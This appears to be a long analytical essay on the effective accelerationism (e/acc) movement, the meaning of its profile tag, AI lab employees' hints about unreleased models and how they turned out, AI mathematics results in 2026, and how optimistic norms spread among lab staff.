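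The "e" mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members came to regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most urgent problems. Guillaume Verdon, the man behind "Beff Jezos", said that he and his friends "decided to troll them a bit". His co-founder, who posts as Bayeslord, called e/acc a "joke label" for beliefs that many people already held. Both spoke in early 2023 in a Twitter Space, a live audio room on the site. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a rough transcript of the conversation.

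A third founder, @zestular, published the first newsletter on 31 May 2022. *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose quoted a 2022 founders' manifesto whose goal was to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness". Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quoted a manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Neither line appears in the founders' second text, which Beff Jezos and Bayeslord posted on 10 July, so both probably come from the May newsletter.

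Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist, had been working at X, Google's experimental research lab. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a garbled transcript of another Twitter Space, he recalled that the secrecy of his project had isolated him even from colleagues, and that he looked for company in Twitter Spaces at three in the morning. He said Twitter locked him out of his original "Based Beff" account after he posted that COVID came from a lab.

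Verdon gave the fullest explanation of his motives in March 2023, when the musician Grimes challenged the founders to a friendly argument. According to an attendee's transcript, diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), he said the founders had all been machine-learning engineers at big technology companies and had used anonymous accounts so that no PR department could censor their posts. He wanted to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes" because friends who worked on powerful technologies had become depressed from everyone telling them they were doing harm.

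That ambition probably explains more of the tag's appeal than the accompanying theory does. An engineer who feels that the public blames him for his work can enjoy being cast as a hero without having read Nick Land.

Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind @BeffJezos in December 2023, when the account had about 67,000 followers. He told the magazine that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that his online persona was intense because the algorithm amplified intensity. By then he had founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up that Fortune (2023) described as still in "stealth". His identification revealed that a prominent opponent of rules on AI chips had a business interest in AI hardware. That interest does not fully explain his views, because he was already holding the late-night conversations in 2021, before he started the company.

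### From entropy to free markets

The July text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, consists of hurried bullet points, which Verdon later called notes for himself. It is still the clearest statement of how the founders reasoned from physics to politics.

e/acc's founders began with "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter supplied with outside energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. Using up free energy, the energy available to do work, increases entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. The founders concluded that futures in which more energy is captured are exponentially more probable. Life fits this pattern because organisms that copy themselves consume more energy, and intelligence fits it because it finds new resources.

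They then extended the pattern to society, describing companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. In their account, markets move resources to whichever of these are useful to civilisation, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. To argue that nobody should interfere with it, they cited a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness improves at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members.

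rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

They reasoned that regulation makes companies and products more alike, which reduces variance and slows improvement. Instead, they argued, people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow and consume more energy. They added that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning it would not matter if the intelligence that spread to the stars were a machine.

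The argument moves from what the universe does to what people ought to do without justifying the step. One reader, commenting under the notes, illustrated this with an imaginary doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor can use physics to predict what will happen to her body, but it doesn't follow that he should let her die. Physics also gives no reason to prefer capitalism, since entropy would increase under central planning too.

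Some supporters reply that resisting the universe is futile, but that would make a movement for acceleration seem unnecessary.

The appeal to Fisher resembles a respectable argument for letting many companies experiment. Fisher's result is narrower than the founders' version, since it concerns heritable variation under natural selection. The argument for experimentation also relies on failures being survivable. Verdon's favourite example was COVID policy, where American states tried different rules and could learn from one another, while China made a single bet. That works if one state's mistake doesn't ruin the others. Doomers fear an AI disaster that would leave nobody to learn from it, and more variance would mean more chances of such a disaster. Verdon granted that high variance has "more potential for downside", but he thought the upside was worth it. His conclusion therefore depends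 on extinction being very unlikely, which Fisher's theorem does not show.

### What the founders had against effective altruists

Verdon thought fear of AI was doing damage. He said friends had grown depressed after reading too much about doom, and that he had heard of suicides. He described e/acc as a counter-virus, designed to spread the same way as the pessimism he was fighting.

Bayeslord's worry was more political. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", was about technologies that could destroy civilisation. As Bayeslord summarised it, Bostrom recommended a world government with global surveillance and predictive policing, though Bostrom only discussed these as things that might be needed if his hypothesis were true. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, was putting money into politics when Bayeslord came to fear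 that people with a theory in favour of control were about to acquire the means to impose it.

The founders did not oppose safety research itself. Verdon told Grimes that as an engineer he wanted AI that worked for people, and said, "Of course I want it aligned." Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quoted Bayeslord saying he never wanted to see another tweet claiming that e/acc was against alignment work. They objected to using safety to justify licences, limits on chips or a pause. A safety researcher at a lab could display the tag without contradicting them.

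Grimes sympathised with much of this but told the founders in March 2023, "You are freaking people out." She said she had recently had to talk a powerful lobbyist out of seeking regulation in response to e/acc posts. Verdon, e/acc's best-known founder, declined to tone it down. He said the founders were "just some anons on twitter", whereas their opponents controlled the minds of executives at the biggest AI companies.

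### Who wore the tag

By September 2023, The Irish Times (2023) had reported that the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their X profiles. Asparouhova named several other sympathisers, including the Notion co-founder Chris Prucha and the Intercom co-founder Ciaran Lee, but wrote only that "some" of the people on her list used the tag.

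Andreessen's case shows that someone could use the label while accepting little of the doctrine. When he joined the founders' Twitter Space in early 2023, he said, "I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist". He said he believed the world had suffered fifty years of stagnation and needed far more technology and economic growth, and asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Verdon replied, although Andreessen had mentioned neither entropy nor the will of the universe. That October, Andreessen named Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimist manifesto.

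Tan took an even milder view. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post by a writer from the older accelerationist scene, quotes him as saying that e/acc was nonpartisan and centered on technological optimism, and that he was "a moderate Democrat and centrist". The blogger, who had long thought e/acc was accelerationism for centrists, found this very funny.

Only weeks earlier, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) had described the same label as a fashion in Silicon Valley's Twitter circles, and argued that anyone who took AGI seriously would see that its aim was "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". The founders' indifference to biology partly supports that reading, but the label in Tan's profile is far too little evidence to attribute that aim to him.

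People could also use the tag to show which side they were on without having a view on thermodynamics. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Andreessen reposted a thread in which another founder told "doomer people" that they had wasted their shot. Fortune (2023) noted that Verdon, whose display name was then "Beff Jezos — e/acc", replied that infiltration had been the doomers' plan all along.

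For many people, "e/acc" in a profile may not have signalled a strong tie to a group. Tim Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, joked that founders who once displayed pictures of bored apes, a cryptocurrency craze, now displayed "e/acc" as a badge of honour. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven sub-labels and quoted an X user who called such tags "pronouns for tech people". Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer who had noticed the tag spreading, told her that its keenest users identified strongly as founders or "builders". Most of the people she saw using it were ordinary users who perhaps hoped to be associated with people like Andreessen. The critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, thought that both EA and e/acc offered an easy way to look like a deep-thinking do-gooder.

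Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of profiles that carried the tag, either overall or by employer. The documented cases lean towards investors and founders, partly because journalists write about famous people. They don't show how common the tag was among engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Follower lists wouldn't show this either, since people also follow accounts they dislike.

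### "You cannot out-accelerate me"

Altman, the most famous lab figure to engage with the movement, did so jokingly. He answered a post by Beff Jezos with "you cannot out-accelerate me", Roose reported in *The Automation Race* in December 2023.

Altman's reply is hard to count as an endorsement, because it committed him to nothing he would have to take back if he changed his mind. A profile tag is at least a lasting claim to belong, which its owner must eventually remove or defend. Altman did not say that AI needed no regulation, that markets should decide the outcome or that machines might as well succeed humanity. Asparouhova's essay quotes him telling the Senate that spring that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent harm. E/acc's founders regarded such statements from big companies as bids for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed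 to restrain.

OpenAI and e/acc were also rivals. Roose described e/acc's coming-out party, titled "Keep AI Open" and held in a San Francisco nightclub a few hours after OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023. A banner there read "Accelerate or Die". The guests wanted companies to publish their AI software, while OpenAI kept its best models proprietary. In that setting, Altman's joke reads most naturally as a boast that OpenAI was already moving faster than the people calling for acceleration.

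Altman's joke still shows that he knew the account, was willing to give it attention, and treated speed as something to brag about. A chief executive who thought acceleration shameful would not have made the joke, even ironically. It is some evidence of his mood in 2023 but almost none of company policy, particularly now that he says safety must set OpenAI's pace.

### How much a cheap signal can tell

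Economists and biologists distinguish signals by how hard they are to fake. Adding or removing "e/acc" in a profile takes a few seconds, so people who don't hold accelerationist beliefs can easily display it too. A signal that is easy to fake can still carry information, but how much depends on who else is sending it.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them (10%) want AI developed at maximum speed. One in five of those believers shows the tag, which makes 20 people. Among the 900 others, 1% show it as a joke, which makes 9. A reader who comes across a tagged employee is looking at one of 29 people, of whom 20 are believers:

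20 ÷ (20 + 9) ≈ 69%

The tag raises the chance of the belief from 10% to 69%. If the joke catches on and 5% of the others display it, there are 45 tagged non-believers, and the chance falls to 20 ÷ 65, or about 31%, even though the believers have not changed. A reader who knows only the believers' habits therefore cannot tell these two labs apart.

People who put "e/acc" in their profiles without believing in it need not be joking. They may mean it in Tan's milder sense, "I am optimistic about technology," which is not a call for maximum speed. The founders' way of writing made this more likely. Bayeslord said they were too busy to write long rebuttals, so they published their principles and left readers to work out the rest. He said that they had not planned to make their position hard to define, but that doing so gave critics less to attack. It also let people who agreed with only some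 of the principles use the label.

A missing tag is even weaker evidence. In the first version of the example, 80 believers and 891 other employees don't have the tag. The chance that an untagged employee is a believer is therefore 80 ÷ 971, or about 8%, compared with 10% before anyone looked at the profile. Most people with strong views about AI don't announce them in their biographies, so a scarcity of tags doesn't show that a lab has few accelerationists.

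An "e/acc" tag can become more revealing as it goes out of fashion, provided that casual users drop it faster than committed ones. Suppose colleagues start to disapprove of the tag, and only 5% of believers and 0.1% of others keep it. That leaves five tagged believers for every 0.9 tagged others, so the chance that a tagged user holds the belief rises to about 85%. If committed users drop it first, perhaps because they care more about their careers, the tag becomes less revealing.

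### The badges of other camps

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", though he also offered "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". He wanted people to accelerate technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better vaccines and more secure software, without handing control to a central authority. He shared e/acc's optimism and its distrust of concentrated power, but he wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up, whereas Verdon would leave that choice to the market. The two tags differ by one letter, so people skimming profiles could confuse them.

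Supporters of slowing down often use the pause-button emoji, as did some of the people who annoyed roon in 2024. It usually means that frontier development should stop for a time, which is a narrower position than "e/acc". It does not specify who should order the stop, how long it should last or which systems it should cover. Roon's later profile line favoured pacing, which need not mean an immediate stop.

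Effective altruists use a small orange diamond emoji, which the charity Giving What We Can encourages people to add to their names if they have pledged to give away at least 10% of their income. The emoji is as easy to type as "e/acc", but it is better evidence of commitment than the other badges because the pledge costs money every year and a false claim would be embarrassing if anyone checked. It is poor evidence of someone's views on AI, however, because many people who take the pledge give to global health or animal welfare and may have no opinion about how fast labs should train new models.

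### The tag in 2026, and the quarrel over open weights

By 2026 people who had followed e/acc disagreed about whether it still existed. Some called it a brief meme that had died, and pointed out that the large meetups in London had stopped. Others thought that far more people shared its outlook than had ever used its name. Both can be true, because an engineer who thinks AI is about as dangerous as any other technology will usually want it soon, whether or not he identifies with e/acc. Accelerationist ideas can remain influential after people stop putting "e/acc" in their profiles. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) still treats accelerationism as an influence on how companies develop AI, and finds its "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology.

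The label was also hard to interpret. Someone who kept "e/acc" in a profile in 2026 might have wanted maximum speed, might have opposed only a permanent halt, as OpenAI's @viemccoy did, or might have forgotten to remove it.

People still dispute whether supporting open-weight models makes someone an accelerationist. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a company that publishes them lets anyone run or modify the model. E/acc supported open weights early. Verdon wanted people to be free to share models and opposed any registration of powerful chips. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) connected accelerationism with Nous Research, which calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company" and works with open-source developers.

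Support for open weights is arguably accelerationist in its effects, though supporters may not intend them. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Competitors can build on them at once, which puts pressure on the leading labs to stay ahead. An agreement among a few labs to pace development would also be harder to maintain if many groups outside it could improve a capable open model.

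Many supporters reply that they are concerned about who controls AI. Verdon argued that people without their own AI would be defenceless against governments and companies that used it to steer them. Someone can accept that argument and still want slower progress at the frontier. They might favour publishing today's models, which outside safety researchers could then study, but want strict rules for a more dangerous model later. Secrecy does not make a company slow either, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and develop new ones very quickly.

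The supporters have the stronger case about what people believe, though their opponents may be right about the consequences. How fast AI should develop and who should control it are separate questions, although e/acc's founders answered both. An employee of a closed lab who puts "e/acc" in their profile is helping to build the concentrated power the founders warned about, so they more likely favour fast development, or enjoy the joke, than agree with the whole programme.

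## Hints about unreleased models, and how they turned out

Employees of frontier labs often see a model months before the public does. They usually aren't allowed to describe it, but some like to let people know they have seen something. X users call this vagueposting, which means hinting publicly at important news without making a claim anyone can check.

A post about an unreleased model can be checked only if some later event could show it to be wrong. "We will release the model on Tuesday" is wrong if no model has appeared by Tuesday night, but "Big week ahead" can't be checked because it doesn't say what will happen.

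An announcement makes a definite claim that the company takes responsibility for. A leak may be just as definite, but the company wanted to keep the information private. Either can be false, but somebody can correct a false claim, which makes it different from a vaguepost even if it misleads just as many people.

Jokes are hard to tell from hints because the same words can serve as either, and a writer who leaves the tone unclear can decide which he meant after seeing how people react. In September 2023 Altman wrote on Reddit that AGI "has been achieved internally", a phrase that an anonymous rumour account had posted the week before. Taken literally, this was false. He soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that OpenAI would not announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

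In August 2024, Altman posted a photograph of strawberries, a hint that didn't commit OpenAI to releasing anything. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman stokes rumors of new OpenAI foundation model Strawberry* described how followers connected it with "anonymous-chatbot" on a public site where people compare models. OpenAI released o1, the model code-named Strawberry, five weeks later.

### January 2025

On 4 January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve too fast for people to follow or predict. He said the story was about either the idea that we live in a simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in AI's takeoff happens, and he liked that it worked in other ways too. No event could refute all of these readings.

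He was more direct on his blog that month, writing that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". NDTV's opinion column *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025) accused him of switching between humility and hype, and pointed out that he had just admitted that his earlier date for AGI, 2025, was "totally random".

Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, then wrote that he rather missed the days "when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". The Decoder's *OpenAI's reasoning expert sees "lots of vague AI hype" on social media* (2025) took this to suggest that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to superintelligence. That is the natural reading, but McAleer didn't describe the path or say how long it would take, and he may have been half joking.

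In the middle of the month, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen offered a theory about why OpenAI's staff had become "almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter". He suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models could produce training data for still better models, and that the company might therefore have crossed a threshold beyond which its systems would automate AI research. According to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025), this fuelled a rumour that OpenAI had already secretly built AGI.

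On Friday 17 January, Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's leading researchers on reasoning, complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and wrote that many research problems remained unsolved and that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence. The following Monday, Altman wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again". He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and told people to "chill and cut your expectations 100x!"

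Nobody can measure whether expectations fell a hundredfold, as Altman asked, but his statement that OpenAI would not deploy AGI in February could be checked, and it was correct. In the two weeks after the post, OpenAI released two products that were useful but were not AGI: Operator, an agent that used a web browser, and deep research, a tool that wrote long reports from online sources.

Gwern had treated the mood of OpenAI's staff as evidence of a secret. But OpenAI had already shown the public in December that o3, its next reasoning model, was much better than o1. That gave researchers enough reason to be cheerful, so their mood was poor evidence of anything further. Wiblin (2026) recalls that expectations of imminent AGI also spread through the wider AI world in early 2025. But in the second half of the year, people came to expect AGI even later than they had before reasoning models arrived.

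### The Erdős claim

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made a checkable claim about the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it proved wrong almost immediately. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of these problems are still open.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, it began with a fairly modest post. The mathematician Mark Sellke then said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made substantial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the vice-president who leads OpenAI for Science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

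Weil was wrong to call the problems "previously unsolved", though Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported Bloom's reply that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta joked that OpenAI's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Both worked for competitors and may have enjoyed OpenAI's mistake, but the correction depended on Bloom's explanation of his own list. Weil deleted his post. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake and that most of the original posts disappeared. It also said the row had obscured GPT-5's real usefulness for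 finding forgotten papers, which can save mathematicians weeks of work.

Weil's post gave a number and named a set of problems, so readers could check it and find that he was wrong. McAleer's post made a far grander suggestion that nobody can ever prove wrong. Judging lab employees only by their public mistakes makes Weil look worse than McAleer and encourages employees to be vague.

### Ten posts and their outcomes

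The table covers posts by employees and heads of four labs, each with a known author and an approximate date. The selection deliberately mixes hints of something to come with claims that people could check, and it includes a denial, a failure and two posts that nobody can judge right or wrong.

The share of successes in the table cannot be used to estimate how often hints come true in general, because the hints are not a random sample. People remember a hint when something impressive follows it and forget the "big week ahead" that came before an ordinary week.

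| Date and author | Post | Most natural reading | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024, Elon Musk, xAI | Grok 3 at "end of year" should be "really something special" | xAI will release Grok 3 by the end of December | xAI released it on 17 February 2025, seven weeks late | 7½ months |
| 7 August 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI | Photograph of strawberries | The "Strawberry" model is coming soon | OpenAI released o1 in preview on 12 September | 5 weeks |
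| 4 January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI | "near the singularity; unclear which side" | AI's takeoff is near or has begun | Nobody can score it | None |
| January 2025, Stephen McAleer, OpenAI | He misses the time before "we" knew how to create superintelligence | OpenAI knows how to build it | Nobody can score it without a method or a date | None |
| 20 January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI | No AGI next month | February's releases will fall short of AGI | Correct | Up to 6 weeks |
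| 1 July 2025, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "now wouldn't that be something", to a user who asked for playable AI-generated worlds | DeepMind is working on them | DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates worlds that users can explore, on 5 August | 5 weeks |
| October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI | GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems | GPT-5 produced new proofs | Wrong, and Weil deleted the post | Days at most |
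| 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, Anthropic | The Jacobian conjecture is false | An AI has found a counterexample | Correct | None |
| About 1 August 2026, Noam Brown, OpenAI | "no Millennium Prize problems (yet)" | OpenAI expects to solve one | OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in early September | 5 weeks |
| About 1 August 2026, Yu Bai, OpenAI | "this is going to be an avalanche" | Many more mathematical results will follow | OpenAI published more than 700 papers at once on 6 October | 9 weeks |

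Three of the delays are about five weeks, which may look as though employees hint when a release is near. But labs release things so often that an empty hint would frequently seem to come true. Suppose a lab brings out something notable every six weeks on average, at irregular intervals. The chance of at least one release in any given five weeks is then

1 − e^(−5/6) ≈ 57%

So more than half of all meaningless hints would seem to come true within five weeks. The strawberries and Hassabis's reply did better because each pointed to a particular kind of product that later arrived.

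Followers often find hints that nobody intended. In August 2026 an OpenAI employee posted about the coding agent Codex, and people on X began to guess when the next big model, Astra, would come out. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) reported that some of them resorted to numerology. Axios reported Astra's release about three weeks later, but that doesn't show the Codex post was a hint.

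*Predicting AI releases through side channels* describes a more careful attempt to predict launches, using the Twitter activity of OpenAI's red team, the people who test a model for dangers. OpenAI gives them access a few weeks before launch, and they might post less if the work keeps them busy. The paper compares the timelines of about 30 testers with known release dates. Their activity dipped slightly before launches, but the effect was too weak to be reliable, and 30 accounts is a small sample.

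### Mathematics in 2026

The Erdős blunder gave sceptics an example of AI hype, but within seven months it was a poor guide to what AI could do. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a 1946 prediction about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Bloom, who had corrected Weil, contributed to the mathematicians' commentary on the result and, according to Alberto in *The month AI conquered math*, predicted similar successes in many other areas of mathematics. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, though he advised readers to be sceptical about the details.

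On 20 July Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the company's Fable model had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. People could check this claim themselves by testing the counterexample.

OpenAI published ten further results from an early version of Astra on 1 August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Brown admitted that there had been other major problems but didn't say how many, so readers can't tell what share Astra solved.

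OpenAI also had no control group. Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. Marcus concluded that OpenAI's PR department had fooled everyone. He had a fair point about Astra, since the ten results did not show that it was far ahead of existing models. But if an already available model could solve half of them too, AI was better at mathematics than people had thought. Mowshowitz made much the same argument in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, and added that a problem is easier to solve once somebody has shown that an AI can solve it.

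Brown's "(yet)" soon came true. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million reward, and one of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. When OpenAI announced its solution on a press call, outsiders had no way to check it. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) contrasted this with the mathematicians in a dispute with the company, who had published Lean proofs of their own work. According to *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026), rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof had circulated before the call, and the company denied all the allegations. OpenAI released its solution later that month, which allowed outsiders to check it.

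The biggest result came on 20 November, when Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

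Months of excited posting had not prepared the public for the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected one around 2035, but cautions that many of them update their numbers only occasionally. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Insiders could not have given much warning, and none in the summer, because Alpöge's own timeline of the advances behind the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November.

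These successes do not confirm the January 2025 rumour that OpenAI had already built AGI, because different models solved the famous problems more than a year later. But anyone who had dismissed the staff's general optimism as empty marketing was wrong about mathematics. Bai's "avalanche", which sounded like typical lab hype in August, fairly described what happened in October.

### Why they do it

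Sincere excitement explains much of the hinting. Bai had been trying Astra on open questions of his own, and he wrote that his jaw had dropped ten times. Anyone in his position would find it hard to stay quiet, and the results justified his enthusiasm. Brown's posts are even harder to explain as salesmanship, because in both January 2025 and August 2026 he volunteered what OpenAI had failed to do.

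Executives have more obvious commercial reasons to drop hints. According to Nolan, Altman and his staff were trying to promote their reasoning models in the weeks before the AGI rumour. Altman's later "feel the AGI" post also advertised a product. Mowshowitz suspected a marketing motive for not testing older models on the same problems as a control group, since this would have taken extra work and made Astra look less special.

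Critics often say that hype is aimed at investors. A KQED programme described a cycle in which big promises attract investment, which creates more hype. The sociologist Alex Hanna said on the programme that AI hype relies on the fear of missing out. Lab employees often own shares, so they also gain when investors are excited. But fundraising doesn't explain the events of January 2025 well. Altman told people to cut their expectations the day before he went to the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. He may have worried that OpenAI's next products would disappoint people who expected AGI, but he was not using the rumour to raise money.

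Rivalry shows in how quickly people at one lab respond to another. Hassabis and LeCun quickly criticized the Erdős mistake, and Alpöge matched half of OpenAI's ten results within a day using his own employer's model. He may have done it out of curiosity as much as competition, and Mowshowitz called it a public service. Hints probably also help with recruiting, since researchers like to work where discoveries are being made, but there is little public evidence that employees post them for that reason.

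The timing of hints could help distinguish some of these motives. Hints meant as marketing should cluster before product launches and concern products the company is about to sell. Hints meant to help with fundraising should be more common before investment rounds, especially from executives, and those driven by rivalry should appear within hours of a competitor's news. An employee who is simply excited should also post about results that have no product attached, including other labs' results. A researcher could test this by choosing accounts in advance and saving every post for a year, so that deleted and forgotten hints are counted too. Private messages from the same weeks would be better evidence, because they would show whether employees told friends the same things they told followers.

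## How norms spread among staff, and how they changed in 2026

Hundreds of lab employees write in the same cheerful tone, and in July 2026 more than a thousand publicly asked for the means to slow their own industry down. Both depend on how employees influence one another, so the motives behind one employee's hint don't explain them.

### Four ways optimism could spread

Labs may hire people who are already optimistic. A researcher who expects AGI soon and looks forward to it is more likely to apply to OpenAI than one who thinks the project is foolish. If hiring explains the optimistic tone of staff posts, new employees should have posted in much the same way before they joined, and the tone should change only as fast as the staff does. Nobody appears to have made that comparison. Hiring alone can't explain why the same people, whom Hao interviewed over several years, came to use more religious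 language. But it could matter a lot at OpenAI, which roughly tripled its staff in a year while French-Owen worked there.

Employees may also learn which posts earn approval. When a chief executive replies to a cheerful post, other employees see it and the writer probably gains followers. If so, staff would write more of whatever leaders reply to, and newcomers would copy colleagues with large followings. In November 2023 Altman replied with heart emojis to many employees' posts of support, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023). Those employees were rewarded for posting, though they may not have posted for that reason.

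Optimism about AI may also attract more attention on X than worry does. In *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, Bose (2026) compared the accounts of optimistic executives, investors and well-known researchers with accounts that focused on job losses. Each post's score was the sum of its likes, twice its reposts and 1.5 times its quotations. The optimistic posts scored 3.12 times as high on average in a sample of 96 posts, and 4.18 times as high in a sample of 763. Adjusting the smaller sample for follower numbers reduced its ratio to 2.69.

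These ratios are less reliable than they look. Bose chose ten accounts for each side, but several returned no posts. In the 96-post sample, the only optimistic accounts seem to have been those of Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The average follower count on the other side was 725,000, exactly that of the journalist Trung Phan. He had the most followers on that side, so every post must have been his. The smaller sample appears to compare two chief executives with one journalist. Bose found no difference when he collected posts by keyword instead of by account, and none on Reddit. He did not study lab staff or whether attention changed what people posted next.

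Employees who own shares have a financial reason to spread good news and keep quiet about bad. If this motive affects their posts, they should be more cheerful before share sales and less cheerful at Google, where one good AI model matters less to the share price. The best evidence is again from November 2023, when investors had offered to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. Fortune (2023) judged that sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. The financial motive explains a campaign to save a share sale better than it explains everyday enthusiasm.

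Finally, the optimism may be partly an illusion caused by pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately doubt a norm but believe that the others accept it. An employee who reads colleagues' cheerful posts and assumes they are sincere keeps quiet about his own worries, which gives others the same false impression. If so, employees would underestimate how worried their colleagues are, and the norm could collapse quickly once they found out. Social media might make such mistakes more common. Bose cites a Northwestern University experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 US election, in which ranking posts by engagement made users worse at judging what other people considered normal.

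The evidence for pluralistic ignorance at the labs is mixed. Researchers readily told Jasmine Sun that AI might kill everybody. An anonymous Anthropic employee, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, described a debate inside the companies about whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". People who argue about that at work are not hiding their doubts from one another, though they may be hiding them from the public. A survey could settle this by asking employees for their own views and what they think their colleagues believe, but no lab appears to have published one.

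### Ten people and their thresholds

All four mechanisms affect whether a person is willing to speak. The number of people who speak also depends on how many others each person waits for. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices that depend on how many others have already made them, such as joining a riot, going on strike or walking out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. A riot, for instance, becomes safer to join as it grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any particular rioter.

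Suppose ten employees each have a worry they might post about, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 posts without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the employee with threshold 1, and the two posts are enough for the employee with threshold 2. The process continues until all ten have posted. At every step the rule is the same:

number acting next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number acting now

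If the second employee's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first employee still posts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two posts, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of posts falls from ten to one.

Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds from 0 to 99. The same small change turned a riot by all 100 into one person breaking a window. He noted that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one demented troublemaker, although the two crowds were almost identical. He therefore warned that inferring what individuals want from what a group does is hazardous.

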